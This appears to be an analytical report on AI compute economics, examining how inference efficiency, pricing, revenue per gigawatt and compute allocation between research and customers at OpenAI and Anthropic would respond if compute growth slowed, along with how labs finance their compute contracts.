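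The larger savings come from using smaller models. A lab can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers (distillation) and send it the easier requests. ChatGPT's automatic mode already chooses a model based on the difficulty of the question. Labs have also trained models to reason in fewer words. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months.

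*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms, after accounting for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A threefold efficiency gain would almost exactly explain how tokens could grow about 10x while chips grow 3.4x, since 3.4 × 3 ≈ 10.

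Suppose the hypothetical lab starts with just enough chips to serve its customers and always uses the same share of its compute to serve them. Each chip's output at a given quality triples every year, and demand grows 10x a year. On the 4x path, the lab can serve 12 times as many tokens after a year, so it keeps up. On the 2x path, it can serve only 6 times as many, which covers 60% of demand after one year and 36% after two. To keep up on the 2x path, the lab would need efficiency to improve 5x a year, and it would have fewer chips than on the 4x path for the experiments that find such improvements.

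It is less clear whether customers see savings of this size. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices and found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The price of the same model hardly changed, and the whole decline came from better models going on sale. Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. Prices also include the seller's profit, so chips could be getting more productive without customers paying less, especially during a shortage.

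The two studies measure prices for different buyers. *The Price of Progress* follows the cheapest models that reach a given score. When it includes all models, prices fall almost half as fast. A customer who switches whenever a cheaper model appears can save a great deal, while one who stays with the same model or always wants the best will save much less. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models has been rising 3x to 18x a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

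Efficiency gains protect existing uses of AI better than new ones. In a shortage, most people could switch to a smaller model that does what last year's best one did. However, heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and often do better on benchmarks than in real use. Cheaper tokens also make more uses worthwhile, so some of the capacity a lab saves goes to new demand.

### Is compute the main limit on adoption?

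Simple uses of AI need little compute. If a billion people each asked ten short questions a day and got 1,000-token answers, the answers would total about 116 million output tokens a second. That is less than 1% of the 20 billion tokens a second that the newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025. Even allowing for busy hours and larger models, the world has enough chips for nearly everyone to use a chatbot, and slower compute growth wouldn't change that.

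Agents let one person use many more tokens, so demand can grow much more from heavier use than from new users. If the 53% of developers who weren't using AI daily in 2025 began using it as much as those who were, demand from developers would roughly double. If the existing daily users went from Meta's average use to Apple's allowance, demand would rise 25-fold. A compute shortage mostly limits this growth in use per person.

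A company's budget can limit its use of AI even when compute is available. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers took up a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month, according to the business school IMD. Uber could still get the tokens but hadn't planned to pay for so many. A compute shortage that raises prices makes a fixed budget run out sooner.

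For many tasks, though, AI is cheap enough that cost doesn't limit its use. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to estimate how time horizons would have grown if spending on each task had been capped at a set fraction of what a person would cost. Even with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Redwood concludes that automation should arrive about as fast as capability allows. That conclusion applies to METR's tasks at the prices companies charged, and Redwood didn't consider whether there would be enough chips if every firm automated such work at once.

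If AI can do valuable work for a small fraction of what it costs to pay people to do it, firms could pay much more for tokens and still save money. Labs could then ration compute by raising prices, which would exclude hobby projects, long videos and speculative agent runs but not the most valuable work. Epoch AI similarly expects the largest models to go to uses that justify high prices, such as coding, and everyday users to move to smaller models. Slower compute growth would probably have little effect on how many people use AI, but a much larger effect on how much work they can hand over to agents.

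## How closely does revenue depend on compute?

Anthropic charges mostly by usage, so a compute shortage that stops customers from handing more work to agents also limits its revenue. But revenue can grow much faster or slower than compute for a year or two. OpenAI has earned close to $10 billion a year per gigawatt of data-centre power since 2023, while Anthropic's figure rose from about $6 billion to about $20 billion in less than a year. A lab whose compute growth halved could keep its revenue growing at the old pace for perhaps two years, mainly by taking chips away from research.

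### OpenAI's $10 billion a gigawatt

In her January 2026 post, Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Sam Altman has called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The table compares Friar's figures with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute. Revenue is the run rate at the end of the year.

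| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Revenue run rate | Revenue per gigawatt | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | 103,000 | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion | 386,000 | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | 1,743,000 | $11,500 |

The close match between power and revenue doesn't show that compute caused the revenue. OpenAI pays for compute with revenue and the investment that revenue attracts. If it spent on compute in proportion to its sales, the two would rise together even if the extra chips brought in no customers. There are also only three data points, from years when OpenAI's models, products and staff were all growing. The first is rounded to 0.2 gigawatts, so the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put revenue per gigawatt between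 $8 billion and $13 billion. Friar also published the figures during a large OpenAI funding round.

The match between revenue and compute also depends on measuring compute in gigawatts. OpenAI's compute grew faster in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts, so its revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40% in two years. Revenue per chip used for inference probably fell further, because inference took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024.

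OpenAI earned some of its revenue without using its own compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and used to pass 20% of the revenue to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Those payments ended after the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

Friar also wrote that more compute would have brought in customers faster. This is plausible for a company that was rationing its products, but nobody can check it. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that compute alone isn't enough. Its revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter and about 50% in the third, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

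Labs arrange most of their capacity long in advance, so a sudden change in compute probably doesn't explain that swing. The loss of Microsoft's payments may have contributed to the weak second quarter. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports a different explanation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the company had hardly featured in discussions of coding tools in the first half of the year. He credited the recovery largely to a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a new agent, ChatGPT Work.

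### Anthropic's revenue outran its compute

Anthropic's accounts are a better test because they are public. The company amended its prospectus on 2 November to include third-quarter results, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). US rules require an auditor to check the annual figures in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones.

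Anthropic's annual accounts show revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue grew about 110-fold over those two years, while spending on compute grew about 17-fold, from $433 million (Epoch AI's figure) to $7.3 billion. Anthropic earned 9 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in 2023 and 63 cents in 2025.

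The gap widened in early 2026, while Anthropic was capping usage and having outages. Its revenue run rate passed $30 billion by early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as a few months earlier, according to Daily Tribune's *Anthropic hits $30B run rate* (2026). Anthropic had ordered a fixed amount of compute in advance, so revenue per dollar of compute rose with sales.

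The next table gives quarterly revenue for 2026, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's first-quarter compute spending is calculated from its half-year total and Tom's Hardware's figure for second-quarter revenue per compute dollar. OpenAI's revenue for the first two quarters is calculated from its third-quarter revenue and reported growth rates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic compute spending | Anthropic revenue per compute dollar | OpenAI revenue | Combined revenue |
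|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.71 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than 75%, but its revenue rose by less than 50%. Part of the reason is that Anthropic paid more per unit of compute, so its physical compute grew more slowly than its spending. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which it described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons.

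OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from investor presentations and unnamed people and can be badly wrong. Its September run rate was widely reported as $70 billion but turned out to be about $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors had used Anthropic's calculation method and added 70% growth to an August figure of $40 billion.

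Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its power capacity for the middle of 2026. Interpolating between capacity at the end of 2025 and outside forecasts for the end of 2026 gives about 4 gigawatts for OpenAI and 3.1 to 3.7 gigawatts for Anthropic in mid-August. The comparison below multiplies third-quarter revenue by four to get an annual rate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue per gigawatt, end of 2025 | $10.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
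| Annual revenue per gigawatt, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $20 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute, 2025 | about $0.80 | $0.63 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute, third quarter of 2026 | about $0.80 | $1.71 |

The figures for OpenAI's revenue per compute dollar are rough estimates. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, and the figure for that year uses revenue of about $13 billion based on that ratio. The 2026 figure assumes that OpenAI spent a quarter of its planned $50 billion in the third quarter.

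The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Partner fees and marketing took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Deducting all of that would still leave Anthropic with about $16 billion per gigawatt, so the accounting difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

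Anthropic's compute spending has been growing only somewhat faster than OpenAI's, which doesn't explain why its revenue has grown so much faster. In early 2026, Epoch AI compared the two labs' revenue from the point when each first reached a $1 billion run rate, and found that Anthropic's was growing about 10x a year and OpenAI's about 3.4x. Revenue can therefore multiply several times over without a matching increase in compute, though Anthropic might have grown faster still with more chips.

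### Five factors

A lab's revenue is the product of five factors:

revenue = compute × share used for customers × utilisation × output per unit of compute × price

Utilisation is the fraction of time that chips set aside for customers are busy. It falls at night, when fewer people are working. Output is the number of tokens a busy unit of compute produces. Price is the average revenue per token, including tokens given away free. Because the factors multiply, a lab that doubles its compute and gets 50% more revenue from each unit will triple its revenue.

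22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) uses similar factors to forecast Anthropic's sales. The firm expects token prices to fall and output per watt to rise with each generation of chips. It also expects the share of compute that earns money to increase as the demands of frontier training level off.

Some of the factors can be worked out from Anthropic's accounts. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using figures that Tom's Hardware took from the prospectus.

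| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on all compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Share spent on paying customers | 44% | 27% | 0.6x |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving them | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6.0x |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |

Most of the growth came from the sixfold rise in revenue per serving dollar. That figure combines utilisation, output, price and chip costs, which can't be separated using the accounts. Chips that were partly idle in 2025 may have been busy a year later. Models became cheaper to run, and customers moved to work they would pay more for. Anthropic also couldn't meet all the demand, which held down its serving costs while its sales rose sharply.

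The share of Anthropic's compute budget going to paying customers fell during the shortage. Even with customers waiting, Anthropic was spending at least 66% of that budget on training, research and internal use. It could have served more customers by doing less research, so the shortage was partly a result of how it divided its compute. A lab facing slower compute growth could divide its compute differently.

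When each chip produces more output, the price of that output tends to fall, because competition pushes labs to pass on their savings. In September, Anthropic said that a task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it had preserved its margins. If the task also needs 40% fewer chips, revenue per chip stays the same. Efficiency raises revenue per chip only to the extent that the lab keeps the savings.

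A price cut can still raise revenue if it attracts enough extra use and the lab has the chips to serve it. Axios calls this a "classic Jevons Paradox", in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total spending on it. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026 and its revenue growth picked up, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. New models came out at the same time, so the price cuts may not have caused the faster growth. A lab with no spare chips would lose revenue from a price cut unless its models also needed less compute to run.

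Labs can also earn money from tokens they used to give away. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. That is only about 2% of its September revenue run rate, but showing ads requires little extra compute.

### Can revenue keep tripling if compute only doubles?

Assume the hypothetical lab earns $10 billion a year when its compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, and that its revenue had been tripling annually. While its compute grew 4x a year, its revenue per unit of compute fell by 25% a year (3 / 4 = 0.75), close to OpenAI's average decline of 23% from 2023 to 2025. To keep tripling its revenue with compute only doubling, the lab would need revenue per unit of compute to rise by 50% a year.

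| Years after the change | Revenue per unit keeps falling 25% a year | Revenue per unit stays level | Revenue per unit rises 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $15 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $23 billion | $40 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | $34 billion | $80 billion | $270 billion |

The first column is probably too pessimistic. With fewer chips, the lab would give up its least valuable uses first, and scarcity would support its prices. The third column is harder to achieve, but Anthropic did much better than that between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, when its revenue per compute dollar rose about 2.5-fold.

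The lab's quickest option is to use a larger share of its compute to serve customers. In the next table, the lab starts at Anthropic's share of 27% and raises it just enough to keep revenue tripling, while utilisation, output and price stay the same. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Years after the change | Total compute | Share for customers | Compute for customers | Compute for everything else |
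|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 41% | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 2.43 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 8 | 91% | 7.29 | 0.71 |

The lab could keep its revenue growing for about two years by moving compute from research to inference. In the third year, it would have to cut its research compute by more than half, and a fourth year would be impossible. After two years, it would have only about an eighth as much research compute as on the 4x path (1.57 million against 11.7 million), so the models it planned to sell later would be weaker. OpenAI would gain less from this shift because it already uses about half its compute for inference. Raising that share to 75% would keep its revenue growing for one year.

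Better utilisation could help for a shorter time. If the chips serving customers were busy 60% of the time and the lab raised that to 80%, for instance by selling cheap overnight processing, it would get a third more output from them. That would keep revenue tripling for about eight months. But utilisation is probably already high during a shortage.

Output per unit of compute can keep improving for longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives annual growth of 4.6 times for agent capacity and 2.6 times for computing capacity, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many AI agents after a year (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8). If better algorithms add the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, output of a given quality per unit of compute grows about 5.3-fold a year. Friar wrote in August that OpenAI also hopes to get more from its hardware through better software and chips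 designed for its own models.

The lab's revenue from that output depends on prices. If the price of a given quality fell by 72% a year, revenue would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of tripling (5.3 × 0.28 ≈ 1.5).

| Annual fall in price at a given quality | Revenue per unit of compute | Revenue growth if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2x | 6.4x |
| 72% | 1.5x | 3x |
| 80% (a fifth of the old price) | 1.1x | 2.1x |
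| 90% (a tenth of the old price) | 0.5x | 1.1x |

The first row uses Zhu's estimate from posted prices, and the last two use the range that Gundlach and colleagues found among the cheapest models. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. The 6.4x in the first row is unrealistic because customers tend to move to larger models that use more compute per token, and because the lab would need enough demand to fill its chips. But the table shows why it is hard to predict how long revenue could keep tripling. That depends less on how fast efficiency improves than on how much of the gain competitors force the lab to pass on to customers.

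PYMNTS reports that Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Reaching that target would take growth of about 1.8x a year, so revenue wouldn't have to keep tripling. Measured AI's projections imply that Anthropic will have an average of about 12 gigawatts in 2028, so it would need about $16 billion per gigawatt, less than it earned per gigawatt in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore meet its target even if compute growth slowed markedly.

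### Better models and wider adoption

The five factors describe what a lab can sell, but revenue also depends on what customers want. It grows through progress, when better models gain new uses, and through diffusion, when existing models spread to more people and tasks. Slower compute growth affects progress directly, but it affects diffusion only if the lab runs short of chips to serve customers.

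You and Bye point to two occasions when AI progress sharply increased revenue growth. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to 3x in 2024. Coding agents may have started a second period of faster growth in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Those figures imply growth of 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 7.5x in 2026 through August.

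You and Bye don't know whether growth will now slow again, as it did after ChatGPT, but they expect diffusion to keep revenue rising for a while even without better models. They suggest that if the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year and capabilities then freeze in August 2027, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

Anthropic's customer figures are consistent with this. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period. If the two measures are comparable, about 70% of the revenue came from companies that were already customers a year earlier.

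These customers might have spent more because the models improved or because more of their employees started using them, and the retention figure doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 already spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so future growth at large companies will have to come mainly from heavier use. OpenAI has more room to turn users into customers, because only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 100 million people, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

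Each lab's revenue grew quickly in quarters when its models were popular and slowly when they weren't. This suggests that progress matters a great deal, but some of that growth came at the other lab's expense. Combined revenue grew more steadily, by 76% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. A lab that slows down alone therefore risks losing customers to better models within months. If compute growth slowed at every lab, none would fall behind for that reason, and revenue would depend more on how quickly existing models spread.

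The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 17% per point. By this rule, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would raise revenue 12-fold. The two labs' combined run rate rose 16-fold from the start of 2025 to August 2026. That period is somewhat longer than the time between the two models' releases, so the rule gives roughly the right size of effect.

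Under this rule, the hypothetical lab's tripling of revenue each year corresponds to a capability gain of about 7 points a year. If halving compute growth slows capability gains by between a quarter and a half, revenue growth falls from 3x a year to between 1.7x and 2.3x. This estimate is too pessimistic for the first year or two because the rule comes from a period when models were improving and spreading at the same time, so its estimate of capability's effect includes all the revenue that came from wider adoption. If progress slowed, customers would still be finding uses for the models they already had.

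## Would a slowdown reinforce itself?

A slowdown in compute growth could reinforce itself in two ways. A lab that moves chips from research to customers will protect its revenue now but have weaker models to sell later. A lab whose revenue falls short of its plans will also have less money for new compute. Neither effect has been strong so far. During the 2026 shortage, Anthropic rationed compute to its customers and kept expanding its research, and it now has enough money to pay for its compute contracts for several years even if revenue disappoints. OpenAI has less revenue relative to its plans and depends more on investors.

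### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. According to news reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year. Epoch AI has also compared Anthropic with two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public. The figures for early 2026 come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware, and count internal use of Claude as R&D.

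| Lab and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

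Epoch calls its 2025 figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. It used a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue to calculate that inference for customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. The result is close to the prospectus's figure of at most 44% for the first half of 2025. The Financial Times, as reported in Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, put paying customers' share of Anthropic's capacity at about 25% by November 2026.

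OpenAI seems to have gone the other way. Inference accounted for about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, guesses that the share in 2026 is close to half or higher. He also explains that labs resist this shift because they want revenue from today's models largely so that investors will pay for better ones. A lab that uses most of its compute to serve customers is in effect admitting that research is no longer worth the money, and its business starts to resemble a cloud provider's.

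### Putting customers first

Suppose a lab uses 60% of its compute for research and 40% to serve customers, as Anthropic did in 2025. Its total compute doubles each year, but the compute its customers need triples. If the lab serves customers first, research gets whatever is left. The last column shows what research would get if it kept its 60% share.

| Years after the change | Total compute | Compute for customers | Left for research | Research at a fixed 60% |
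|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

In the first year, research compute still grows, so the lab might not notice a problem. In the second year, research compute halves, to below its level when the slowdown began. In the third year, customers would need 10.8 units of compute and the lab would have only 8. If the lab had protected research instead, it could have served only 44% of customer demand after two years (1.6 of 3.6 units).

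A lab that started at Anthropic's more recent share for customers, 27%, would have a year longer before its research compute fell.

The effect on capability depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In its main scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. By that rule, after two years the lab that puts customers first would be doing research about 41% as fast as if it had kept 60% of its compute for research (√(0.4 / 2.4) ≈ 0.41). The square root is an assumption. The comparison also leaves out AI systems' help with research, which would widen the gap because the lab that puts customers first would have weaker models.

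A lab can make up for neglected research later because its total compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples each year and capability research normally gets half of it. A lab that starts a year late can follow the same path, always a year behind, with only an eighth of its compute. If compute only doubled each year, a lab one year behind would need a quarter of its compute, and it would have to fall two years behind to get by with an eighth. This slower growth therefore doubles the delay a lab must accept to free a given share of its chips for customers.

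Cuts to research might also take a while to affect released models. Final training runs for released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and similar work. A lab with that split could halve its R&D compute and still complete every planned final training run by cutting the other work by 56%. The next model would arrive on time, but later ones would be worse because fewer experiments had been run.

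### What labs have actually cut

When compute ran short in spring 2026, the labs mostly cut what customers received. Anthropic tightened its usage limits during peak hours, and OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around peak hours and reset times. AI companies also divided their subscriptions into more tiers, from free plans to ones costing over $200 a month.

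Anthropic's research doesn't seem to have suffered. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. This is the opposite of what happens in the example.

Anthropic gave up a lot of short-run revenue by using compute for research instead of serving customers. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its compute budget, about $0.9 billion, from research to customers, it might have earned another $6 billion in those six months, or 38% more. The true figure is probably lower, because the customers still waiting may have had less valuable uses for the tokens.

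Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect research. According to Mowshowitz, its business plan centers on having AI systems develop their successors, and the company claims in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. But in early 2026 it also had plenty of cash and no public shareholders. A lab that struggled to pay its bills would find it harder to turn down billions of dollars in immediate revenue.

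### Where the money comes from

Labs pay for compute with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue later. Selling shares is the simplest way to raise that money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised about $79.4 billion for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that at the end of September it already had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, against only $6.2 billion of debt.

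The debt figure is low because other companies do much of the borrowing. In a lease, another company buys the chips or builds the data centre, and the lab pays rent for years. The owner often raises the money through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets.

Suppliers also help to finance their own sales. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spending over $100 billion on Amazon's computing services in the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and expects to supply it with more than $20 billion of capacity. Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of stock as part of Anthropic's listing, according to Asianet Newsable's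 *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

### What if revenue falls short?

In early 2026, Amodei explained the danger of ordering too much compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reports his example of a lab that buys $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027. If the lab's revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

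Forecasts can easily miss by more than that. Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. It would reach only $250 billion if it grew 5x a year, and $100 billion if the second tenfold increase came a year late. A lab that wants to survive such errors has to order less compute than it hopes to need, so uncertainty about revenue slows compute growth even before revenue falls short of the forecast.

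A lab that has signed compute contracts can't easily save money by using less. The table shows the largest deals that Tom's Hardware found in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | Only if there is a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $121 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $115 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
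| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | Only for that reason or if capacity isn't delivered |

If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and its contract with Amazon has similar terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

Anthropic could nevertheless survive a long period of disappointing revenue. Its commitments due by the end of 2030 total about $447.5 billion, according to The Tribune. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would bring in about $289 billion over four and a quarter years. Adding $211 billion in cash, investments and money from the listing gives $500 billion, enough to pay those commitments with about $50 billion left over. But other operating expenses, some of which don't use cash, are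 about $21 billion a year, so the money would probably run out in 2030.

That is a severe test for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. Anthropic could still pay for the compute it had already ordered, but it would have no money left to order more. Weak revenue would therefore reduce new orders first, and compute growth would slow a year or more later.

Because of the SpaceXAI contract, weak revenue could slow compute growth much sooner. The contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. That is almost as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice to save this money, but it would lose the chips. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could also lose the chips when its revenue is strong.

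OpenAI has less room for error. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and earned roughly $13 billion in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. Parekh reports that it expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $40 billion a year, it would take in about $170 billion by the end of 2030, less than a quarter of its expected compute spending. However, OpenAI isn't contractually bound by its forecast and could revise it.

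### Will investors keep paying?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute. Its case study is Anthropic's $50 billion building programme. Lenders have covered nearly the whole sum, with the $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity.

The interest rates show how much lenders worried about Anthropic. The TPU loan has three parts, and Broadcom's guarantee covers two of them.

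| Part of the loan | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | First |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Investors without Broadcom's guarantee wanted a return 2.75 percentage points higher than those who lent the $24 billion. Part of that difference compensates them for being repaid last, so the guarantee is worth at most 2.75 points. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could afford this, but Epoch's evidence doesn't show that investors would have lent the full amount without a guarantee.

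Only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion had no support from Broadcom or Google. The case study is therefore strong evidence that lenders trust those two companies, but weaker evidence that lenders trust Anthropic. Broadcom and its partners want to use similar deals for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The TPU deal covers slightly more than one gigawatt, so at the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would need up to $690 billion of loans. If Broadcom or another supplier had to guarantee the same proportion of those loans, the guarantees would total about $600 billion.

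The strongest objection to Epoch's conclusion is that the companies supporting the labs are themselves running short of cash. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now have more capital expenditure than cash from operations, which had never happened to Google in its 22 years as a public company. These four companies and Microsoft together spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and analysts expect them to spend over $1 trillion in 2027. They increasingly need outside investors too.

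The same few companies also support the labs in several ways. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and offer competing models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic's sales, its investors' wealth and its guarantors' finances could all weaken together, and the guarantees would be worth less if many borrowers needed them at the same time.

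Anthropic is also starting to buy more of its own chips and install them in rented data centres. This should keep its running costs down, but it will leave less cash for other purposes.

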